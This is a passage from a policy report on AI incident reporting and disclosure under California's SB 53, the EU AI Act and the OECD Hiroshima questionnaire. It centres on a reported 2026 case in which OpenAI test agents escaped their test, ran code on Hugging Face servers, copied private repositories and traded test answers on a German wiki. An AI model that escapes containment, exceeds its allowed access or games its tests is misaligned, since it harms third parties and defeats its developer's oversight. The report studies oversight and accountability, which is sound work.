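- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
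- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face incident, and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near the $1 billion that the Act treats as catastrophic, which leaves deception as the only possible ground under the Act. The Act excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion might not apply. California would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, not merely got past its defences, and that the deception had made a catastrophe materially more likely.

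The Act has a clear advantage for incidents in testing because it covers frontier models even before their release. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report would have been due by 4 August if counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to Hugging Face. It would have been due by 12 July, while agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, if counted from the alert on 27 June. But the state could use the June date only if what staff found then was already a critical safety incident.

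The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by a different list of harms: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. Harm to property seems the closest fit, though the Act doesn't define how much harm counts as serious.

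The Act itself sets no reporting deadline in days. OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Five days from 20 July would have been 25 July.

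It is harder to say whether the reporting duty applies during testing at all. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that lawyers and legislators were unsure what happens when a model escapes from a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption probably puts the incident outside the reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report it but that the rule may not cover future incidents.

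The case for a duty is stronger here because OpenAI was already selling one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, an unreleased research model, did most of the damage. If it had escaped alone, the argument for an exemption would have been much better. This is odd, since regulators probably have more need to hear about the stronger model that nobody outside the company has seen.

Regulators would also benefit from hearing about near misses, such as the agents' behaviour in May and June. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the EU's code tells companies to consider near misses when they reassess their own safety rules. But the code requires them to report only serious incidents to the AI Office. In the United States, members of Congress have introduced a bill that would make companies report a model's attempts to evade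 human oversight, which would come closer to covering the behaviour in May and June.

### Incidents that outsiders found first

OpenAI was much slower to disclose other escapes. In the spring, its agents left about 18,000 messages on a German-language wiki for programmers, where they swapped answers to test questions. Outside researchers made this public on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed it the next day, although its leaders had known for weeks.

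The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI handled the Hugging Face incident as a security incident, for which companies have an established routine, and the wiki incident as "misalignment", meaning that a model did something its developer didn't intend. No routine existed for announcing misalignment. After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer.

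Reporters disagree about whether the EU received a formal report on the wiki. When journalists asked about it on 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied, "We have indeed received an incident report," as quoted in The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). The Next Web and Fortune took him to mean a report on the wiki, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had never filed one. Regnier may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face. He wouldn't say when the report arrived, so it is hard to tell which incident it covered or whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

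In a third, clearer case, independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggests that the company reads "serious incident" narrowly, which fits its pattern of reporting the most damaging case promptly and leaving outsiders to find the others.

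The number of unreported cases may be large. Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents of similar misbehaviour across the leading developers. The two figures can't be compared because nobody has agreed on what counts as one incident. Opening a forbidden web page and taking over a company's servers might each count as one.

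The Commission published a common template for reporting serious cases in November 2025. Regnier told companies that a report was "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures they planned to take. But the reports will be comparable only if companies use the same threshold for deciding when to file one. On 16 September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment faster. If each developer writes its own framework, the company that counts cases most carefully could report the most, and a regulator could easily conclude that its models are the worst.

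### What developers tell one another

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Meta later disclosed a similar case, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted other developers to check their records or publish what they already knew, though it doesn't prove either. Before OpenAI's statement, a developer that found one escape could have dismissed it as a fault in its own set-up.

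Developers have shared information about outside attackers for longer than they have about failures of their own models. In a threat intelligence report, a company describes how people have misused its models and how it stopped them, so that others can recognise the same methods. Anthropic's report of September 2026, for example, described the surveillance system in Mali. Such a report is fairly comfortable to publish because the wrongdoer is someone else and the company has usually caught them. It is harder to publish an account of your own model breaking into another company, so a long record of threat reports is weak evidence that a developer will be equally frank about its own failures.

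The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's AI safety body. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers and worrying new capabilities. Agents that escape from a test could fall under any of these. OpenAI's public statement in July doesn't mention the forum, so outsiders can't tell whether members heard about the warning signs before the public did.

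A private channel lets companies exchange technical detail that would be dangerous to publish, and competitors may speak more freely where customers and lawyers can't listen. But escaped agents often harm people who aren't AI developers, such as the volunteers behind a German wiki, who would never see a message sent through the forum. In the Hugging Face case, the most important exchange was directly between the two companies' security teams, a week after the damage was done.

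### How much to publish, and how soon

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack so that the whole industry could study them. He wrote that an unprecedented event "deserves an unprecedented response", as quoted in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. His own company's disclosure shows one benefit of speaking early. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to a model it could run on its own computers and said so publicly within days, which gave other defenders time to prepare one too.

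Attackers can read disclosures too, and a precise description of an unrepaired flaw can help them exploit it. To limit this risk, OpenAI published in stages. It told the software's developer first, then gave the public a general account, named the affected product a week later and held back most of the technical detail until late August.

That order makes sense for the flaws, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also delayed disclosing the warning signs. Another developer running similar tests could have immediately used the fact that OpenAI had received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, while an attacker would have gained very little from it. A better reason for delay was that OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and a hasty account might have been wrong. But it could still have said in July that it had seen earlier signs and was investigating them.

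Lawsuits are a more serious obstacle to candour. If OpenAI did tell California's investigators about more than 80 losses of control, its answer is now part of the case against it, and the state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation. OpenAI complains that California is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the company is safer if it doesn't count its own losses of control.

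The EU has tried to soften this. Its code of practice states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission takes the same position on its template. Hennis argues that this wording makes it easier for companies to report doubtful cases. The protection is modest, because a regulator can still act on what the report reveals.

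Staying quiet has risks too. Outsiders found the wiki and RubyGems incidents anyway, and OpenAI then had to explain both the behaviour and the silence. In his complaint, Bonta faults the company for withholding information as well as for losing control of its agents. A legislature could reduce penalties for incidents that a company reports fully and on time, while keeping them for incidents it conceals. It would have no settled model to copy. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals for AI incident reporting conflict on design and purpose, and that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made such reports compulsory.

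Leniency would help only with incidents that companies notice, and OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the agents while they were inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed them because it had its own intrusion detection system and staff to investigate the alarms. The German wiki, by contrast, had been dormant for some time before the agents arrived.

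## What the EU AI Office and downstream companies receive in confidence

AI developers must document much more for European regulators and business customers than they publish. Under the AI Act, they keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give a shorter set of documents to downstream providers. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess the harm their models could do, and most have agreed to report the results to the AI Office before release. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand this information and to check it by testing the models, which California can't do. The public sees none of these documents and may never learn what the regulator concluded from them.

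### Who sees what

*Article 53* of the AI Act entitles the AI Office to ask how a company trained and tested its model and what the tests found. Under *Annex XI*, how much detail the company must give depends on the model's size and risk. Downstream providers are entitled to enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. Neither entitlement covers free, open-source models whose weights and architecture are public, unless they carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

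The EU's code of practice offers companies a standard form, the *Model Documentation Form*, for both sets of documents. Its tick boxes show who may see each answer. The table applies the form to an invented model with 730 billion parameters, trained on 34 trillion tokens of text with 2.4 × 10^26 computing operations. The last row comes from a different part of the code, which covers only models with systemic risk.

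| Fact about the model | Public summary | Downstream provider | National regulator | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Nothing | 500 billion to 1 trillion | 500 billion to 1 trillion | 730 billion |
| Amount of training text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Nothing more | 30 trillion tokens | 34 trillion tokens |
| Computing operations | Nothing | Nothing | About 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
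| Data sources | Kinds of source, some names | Kinds of source, how the developer cleaned the data | Also how it obtained and chose the data | Also how it obtained and chose the data |
| Steps against bias in the data | Nothing | Nothing | A description | A description |
| Tests for systemic risk | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Full results, with samples |

Developers also use about 200 words on the form to explain how and why they made their main design choices in training. Orr wanted developers to disclose reasons like these, but only regulators receive them through the form.

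Developers must give downstream providers the information intended for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office must request information, state its purpose, and ask only for the items it strictly needs at the time. National regulators must make their requests through the AI Office. These limits protect companies from broad, speculative requests, but they also mean that the AI Office doesn't automatically hold a completed form for every model. It therefore can't readily compare all developers to find outliers, which is one of the main benefits of a common form.

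### Reports on the most advanced models

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of models with systemic risk must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. Under the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers cover these duties in a Safety and Security Model Report, which they send to the AI Office before putting the model on the market.

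The Model Report should contain much of what Reed and colleagues couldn't find in the system cards of 2025:

- all test results relevant to systemic risk, with the scoring method, the elicitation and any human baseline;
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
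- the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

Random samples prevent the developer from picking the most reassuring answers, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. The code also requires developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Mowshowitz asked what result would have put Claude Mythos 5.2 over Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk. Anthropic has signed the code, so the AI Office should have at least part of the answer.

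Developers must also describe how they use the model to build, supervise or test other models, and how they plan to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of AI. SB 53 doesn't specifically require either.

But the AI Office may still struggle to compare the reports. Each developer sets its own risk levels, and the code lets it express a risk as a word such as "moderate", as a position on a grid, or as a probability and an amount of damage in euros. An official who receives "moderate" from one company and "1–2%" from another can't tell which model is more dangerous. Smaller companies may also give less detail.

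### Powers to check and to punish

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model, or bring in outside experts to do so, if that information isn't enough or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the procedural rules the Commission adopted in July, sets the limits of this access. Testers can get all the access the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights and the computers that run it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs that would record what the testers did, so that the developer can't learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

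Finding the testers may be harder. The rules require the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working with developers. For example, METR has had agreements with Anthropic, and SecureBio assessed a model for OpenAI.

If the Commission finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the developer to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that a developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach.

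*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request, gives incomplete or misleading answers, or refuses access to its model. A company therefore has less room to use phrases such as "may include personal information" when it answers a direct question than when it fills in a public form.

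Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the breach to act, but each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

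TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests at a briefing on 1 September and described two lines of inquiry. For one, about copyright, it sent requests to more than 30 companies, including some that had published no training-data summary. The other was about the safety of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

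Virkkunen didn't name the companies. She said the Commission hadn't sent the safety questions to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. The formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that Euronews reported in October covered much the same subjects and may have been part of this round.

A Model Report should already describe a developer's security measures and the access it gives outside evaluators. The Commission may have asked about them because some recipients hadn't signed the code, because their reports lacked detail, or because it wanted to check what they had written. Outsiders can't tell which, and only the first two reasons would suggest that the reporting system had failed.

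They also don't know how the companies answered. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send another request to a company that doesn't reply, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. No fine had become public by early December. The only visible change is that companies have published many more training-data summaries since July. The requests may have contributed to this, but the new threat of fines may have too.

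The Commission would rather hold private talks with developers than use its formal powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice". It had held them for a year before August and planned to continue.

### A hospital that builds on someone else's model

If the hospital group from earlier chooses a supplier and builds its appointment assistant, it becomes a downstream provider with legal duties of its own. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that a chatbot must now tell people they are dealing with AI, and that AI-generated images, video and audio must carry machine-readable marks. The group can write the notice to patients without help. But if the assistant speaks, the group needs to know whether the model marks its audio or whether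 the group must add the marks itself.

*Annex XII* lists the minimum the supplier must provide, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use rules, the size and format of inputs and outputs, the technical means of building the model into a product, and the type and origin of the training data. It has no separate item for marking or test results, but the hospital can argue that it needs both because Article 53 entitles it to information that lets it understand the model's limits and comply with the Act. The supplier can answer that some of this is a trade secret, which Article 53 also protects.

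The hospital will need more information if it extends the assistant to sort emergency patients by urgency, a use the Act treats as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 if the tool is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The hospital must then prepare its own technical file. *Annex IV* requires the hospital to explain the tool's purpose and how the tool works with other software, including other AI systems. Where relevant, the file must also contain datasheets on the training data's origin, its main characteristics and how the developer selected it.

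The hospital may not have those facts about the underlying model. The documentation form tells it the kinds of data source and the cleaning methods, but the parts on the data's main characteristics and the steps against bias are only for regulators. If the tool ranks elderly patients too low, a national regulator can find out through the AI Office what the developer did about bias, but the hospital, which has to answer for the tool, can't. It would have to get the information by contract or test the tool on its own patients' records, which it should do anyway.

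Regulators may not be ready either. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single contact point for supervising AI products. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

If the supplier refuses to provide the documents, the hospital can complain to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened two days before enforcement began. The hospital must give its name on the form, where it explains why it counts as a downstream provider, sets out the facts and the rule it thinks the supplier broke, and attaches any evidence. The AI Office can then demand the documents itself, order the supplier to comply, or seek a fine. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint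 and later wants to drop them, it must first hear the hospital's views.

This gives the hospital some leverage, because a supplier may choose to send a few pages rather than explain itself to officials in Brussels. It works best when a supplier refuses outright, but a supplier is more likely to send something vague. The hospital must then persuade officials that the document doesn't give it a good understanding of the model, which is partly a matter of opinion. The Commission's instructions also set no deadline for a decision, and a hospital that has to open a service next month can't wait indefinitely.

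Complaining could also damage the hospital's relationship with a company it depends on. The Commission promises to keep complaints confidential, but under its procedural rules, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for formal proceedings accepts that the company under investigation may see them.

Few other people can use this channel. Anyone can use the general *AI Act complaints tool*, but it doesn't accept complaints about model developers' duties, so a novelist can't use it to report a missing training-data summary. Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously through a whistleblower tool, which the Commission describes in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This tool may be the AI Office's best chance of learning that a developer's confidential report is false.

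### Who can read the case file

Even the company under investigation sees only part of the evidence. Under the procedural rules, it can't see the file until the Commission sends its preliminary findings. It then receives the documents cited in those findings, with other people's secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts the company has named in advance can read the full file, and they can't share it with the company. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents even from them. The rules give no access to the complainant or the public.

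The arrangement resembles the court protective orders that keep trade secrets from competitors. A file on one developer may contain documents from a rival or from a customer such as the hospital, and neither would share information freely if the developer's staff could read it. But the engineers who best understand the model can't examine all the evidence against it. In response to an earlier draft of the rules, CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection for the models.

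On 12 October the Commission published a draft of similar rules for AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that these companies, too, would get access to the file only through outside advisers. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

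### The case for confidentiality, and its limits

The best argument for confidential disclosure is that it can cover information that shouldn't be published, such as random samples of a model's answers to questions about biological weapons or a full description of how a developer guards its weights. A regulator that can't see this information has to take the developer's word that the model is safe. Confidentiality also weakens the kind of trade-secret objection that xAI raised in California, because rivals don't see what a company sends to the AI Office.

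Because Model Reports are confidential, only the AI Office and any experts it appoints can check them for false claims. Outsiders could fault Google's 2025 system card and accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety framework only because both documents were public. Christoph describes the AI Office unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to expand supervision of general-purpose models to at least 160 staff by 2030. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also advises the AI Office and national regulators, but it can't replace staff who read every report.

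The Commission also intends to place more trust in companies that sign the code, and to send more requests to those that don't. This rewards signing and saves staff time. But Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, so the Commission may ask the fewest questions of the companies with the most capable models. If it accepts a weak assurance from one of them in private, competitors and customers won't know to object.

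I think the AI Office should keep most of this evidence secret but publish more of its conclusions. It could report, without naming any company, how many Model Reports it has received, which faults are common, and how it interprets disputed terms, such as whether "user conversations" includes rated replies.

The code already allows for some public checking. Developers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies for the exemption for similarly safe models. Developers ordinarily can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. But the evaluators see only the model, so they can report that it is dangerous without knowing whether the developer had told the AI Office about the danger.

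## The OECD questionnaire for AI developers across countries

The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework is a voluntary questionnaire about how companies manage AI risks. It is open to organisations in dozens of countries, and anyone can read the answers. By contrast, the reports that developers send to the AI Office are detailed and secret, and they serve one legal system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the framework for the G7. By 30 November 2026 it had published 60 reports from more than 40 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some supporters hope that one report could serve several countries, but at present it can't replace any document that EU or Californian law requires.

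### From a G7 summit to 39 questions

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. That December their ministers adopted a code of conduct that encourages developers of advanced AI to take 11 actions, such as identifying risks and reporting on them publicly. The code was voluntary and had no monitoring system. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot* (2024) explains that the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to track whether companies applied the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire in summer 2024 and launched it on 7 February 2025.

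The first version of the OECD questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The sections cover risk identification, risk management and security, public reports about AI systems, company governance and incidents, labels for AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.

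Most of the questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* are open-ended, such as "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" But companies can answer only yes or no when asked whether they use incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. Another question is whether the company discloses privacy policies that cover personal data and users' prompts. A developer could answer yes and link to a policy whether it trains on every conversation or none.

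The OECD publishes the answers in full and says it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them. Companies that file regularly can get recognition under the OECD's HAIP Brand, but the OECD warns that this recognition does not endorse their practices or certify that they follow the code.

### Three answers to the same question

The opening question is how the company defines and classifies AI risks, including "unreasonable" ones. Three leading developers answered it in April 2025.

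OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes two levels of dangerous capability. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. OpenAI also sorts company-wide risks by likelihood and impact into those it can accept, must reduce or won't tolerate.

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a taxonomy of safety, privacy and security risks, along with "Critical Capability Levels", which are thresholds at which a model might cause severe harm, either because people misuse it or because it deceives its overseers. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with a single sentence that refers the reader to a section of the company's website. Most of its other answers do the same.

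A reader can't rank the three companies from these answers, and a ranking would mostly measure how much effort each put into the form. Neither OpenAI nor Google says in its answer what a model would have to do to reach a given level, so it's unclear whose safeguards would start first. Anthropic's answer is the least informative, but the company had already published a long safety policy elsewhere.

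Outsiders also cannot verify most of the answers. One exception is Anthropic's statement, elsewhere in its report, that it publishes a system card or an addendum with each model release, which anyone can check. Critics had already used the G7 code in this way against Google. In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology cited the code among the promises that companies were breaking when they released models without timely safety reports. Google filed its answers nine days after that article.

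Anthropic's links are also a problem because web pages change. The company filed its answers in April 2025. By July 2026, its *Voluntary Commitments* page described the compliance framework it had since written for SB 53. Someone who follows the link today will read a later policy and may mistake it for the one Anthropic had when it filed.

The answers to the question about secure testing show that general answers give little warning of risks. OpenAI wrote that it tests unreleased models in environments with restricted access, audit logs and monitoring. Google wrote that its testing environments were "appropriately secured". Neither said whether a model under test could reach the internet. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. A regulator who read both answers in 2025 would have had no reason to question OpenAI more closely than Google.

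### Who has answered and who hasn't

The OECD published the first 19 reports at the start of May 2025. It had published 25 by the end of the year, and the total was still 25 when it launched a new version of the questionnaire in May 2026. It published 31 more on 2 October and another four in November.

Of the 35 reports from 2026, 16 came from organisations that had filed before, so that growth is smaller than it looks. Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, including RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. No French organisation had filed in 2025, and France held the G7 presidency in 2026, so official encouragement probably helped. The other participants include telecoms companies, consultancies and a Korean preparatory school.

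Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer are missing from the responses. Chinese companies were probably not eligible, because in January 2026 the framework accepted only organisations from OECD countries and others that had joined certain international AI agreements. Bogen and colleagues pointed out that this rule also excluded companies from 13 countries whose governments officially support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

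The OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged in May to complete the new version of the questionnaire, but only about 20 of them had a report on the OECD's site six months later. Amazon, which had filed in 2025, and Mistral were among those without one.

A company's failure to answer the OECD questionnaire isn't good evidence that it is secretive. The companies that haven't responded include IBM, which came first in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, as well as xAI and Midjourney, which came last.

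### What the first reports were worth

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 of the reports in September 2025. The OECD (2025) concluded that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. This conclusion relies on the companies' own accounts, which the OECD hadn't checked, so it couldn't say how well any of the methods worked.

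Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* for the legal news service MLex, reported that the answers varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure. Hersey also noted that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on their governance. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of companies to follow EU rules outside the EU as well. If it applies here, the law may be making companies' practices more alike, and the questionnaire may only be recording the change.

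Bogen and colleagues went further than the OECD. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who had designed the framework, filed reports or might use them. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Companies often did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates.

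The companies best able to give detailed answers sometimes gave less detail. Bogen and colleagues found that some large developers under heavy public scrutiny relied on links to their own documents, while smaller organisations tended to answer in the form itself. Anthropic's report relies on links in this way.

A stricter form would make the answers easier to compare, but fewer companies might fill it in. Researchers at the University of Tokyo, whose work Bogen and colleagues summarise, interviewed 11 participants and met objections when they proposed scoring the reports. Companies with weak practices have an obvious reason to object. But without scores, companies with strong practices are at a disadvantage, because customers can't easily see that they are ahead.

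Answering the questions seems to help some companies settle who is responsible for what and find gaps in their policies. It is harder to find an outsider who has made a decision because of a report. About half of the survey's respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. The team recruited them through LinkedIn and specialist mailing lists, so awareness is probably lower among ordinary business customers. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could give weight to good reports when they buy AI products.

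Brookings discloses that it receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that one contributor had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the assessment came out. The assessment's criticisms of large developers make it hard to argue that it flatters the donors.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched the second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, mainly to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized companies. In a press release, the OECD (2026) called the new process "streamlined". The number of main questions fell from 39 to 31, but the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is longer than the original because many questions now have tick boxes and follow-up questions.

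Companies first state whether they develop models, build applications or use AI systems made by others, and the OECD recommends questions for each role. This addresses one complaint about the first version, which left many companies unsure what applied to them. The OECD also added questions about AI agents and about how a company decides that a severe risk has become unreasonable.

The tick boxes make some answers much easier to compare. On secure testing, a company can now tick network isolation, restrictions on outbound internet access, and limits on high-impact capabilities during tests. If this version had existed in 2025, readers could have seen whether OpenAI claimed to restrict its agents' internet access, but not whether the restriction worked. Companies may also skip the boxes and describe their approach in general terms.

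Other boxes are less useful. Among the "safeguards" for lawful use of training data, a company can tick boxes to state that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of the material, or that it prepares data through a "transformative" process. These sound more like arguments from a copyright defence than steps to protect authors. Another box is for consulting an intellectual property lawyer.

The OECD followed Brookings' suggestion to mix structured and open questions, but not its suggestion about audits. Companies can report that outsiders tested their systems, yet the form has no place to show which answers an independent auditor has confirmed. Political support also looks weaker than it did in 2023. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the statements G7 leaders adopted after the launch didn't mention the Hiroshima process.

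### One report for several legal systems

The OECD designed the framework to reduce duplicate work for companies that operate in many countries. Version 2.0 lists the EU's code of practice and the US government's risk management framework among the standards a company can say it follows. The table compares the framework's questions with the EU's rules, including the code, and with California's two laws.

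| Subject | What the OECD asks | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | How the company sets thresholds | Measurable risk levels, reported to the AI Office | Thresholds in a published framework |
| Governance | Who makes decisions about risk and who is accountable | Defined responsibilities for risk | Internal governance, described in the framework |
| Security of model weights | Tick boxes and a description | A detailed account for the AI Office | A description in the framework |
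| Test results | Which kinds of results it publishes, with links | Full results for each model, with samples | A summary for each new model |
| Training data | How it provides information about sources, with links | A summary for each model, on a fixed template | A summary covering twelve categories |
| Incidents | How it records incidents and shares reports | A report on each serious incident | A report on each critical safety incident |
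| Internal use of models | No specific question | How it uses the model to build other models | Regular summaries of risk assessments |

The three systems overlap most on thresholds, governance and security, where they all require or invite developers to describe company policy. A developer could write that description once and adapt it. METR (2025) published an example of a developer's safety framework that covers much of this material, with separate headings for outside evaluators, model reports, internal use and serious incidents. Anthropic already uses one compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and lists the G7 code as a related commitment. In practice, companies reuse their legal documents to answer the questionnaire.

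A company's answers to the OECD about test results, training data and incidents would be of little use to a regulator, because they describe how the company usually reports, while the law requires the report itself. Updates would also be too infrequent for incident reporting, since the OECD invites them once a year and California requires an incident report within 15 days.

Confidentiality is harder to fix, because the OECD publishes everything companies send and so forbids them to include confidential information. Companies could therefore never include the most valuable parts of a report to the AI Office, such as samples of a model's answers about weapons. A shared system would need a confidential section, and governments would have to agree on who could read it.

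The OECD warns that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to" other frameworks. A government could still accept some of the answers as proof that a company had met a particular duty, but it would first want someone to check them.

The answers may still have legal consequences. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the ban isn't limited to the documents the Act requires. If a large developer falsely told the OECD that it had a safeguard against such a risk, California could probably use the answer against the developer. That gives the questionnaire a little legal force, which it otherwise lacks, but it also gives companies another reason to answer vaguely.

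### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies meeting in Paris and by video signed a broader declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The French presidency's published text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), credits the Hiroshima process with helping to lay the groundwork.

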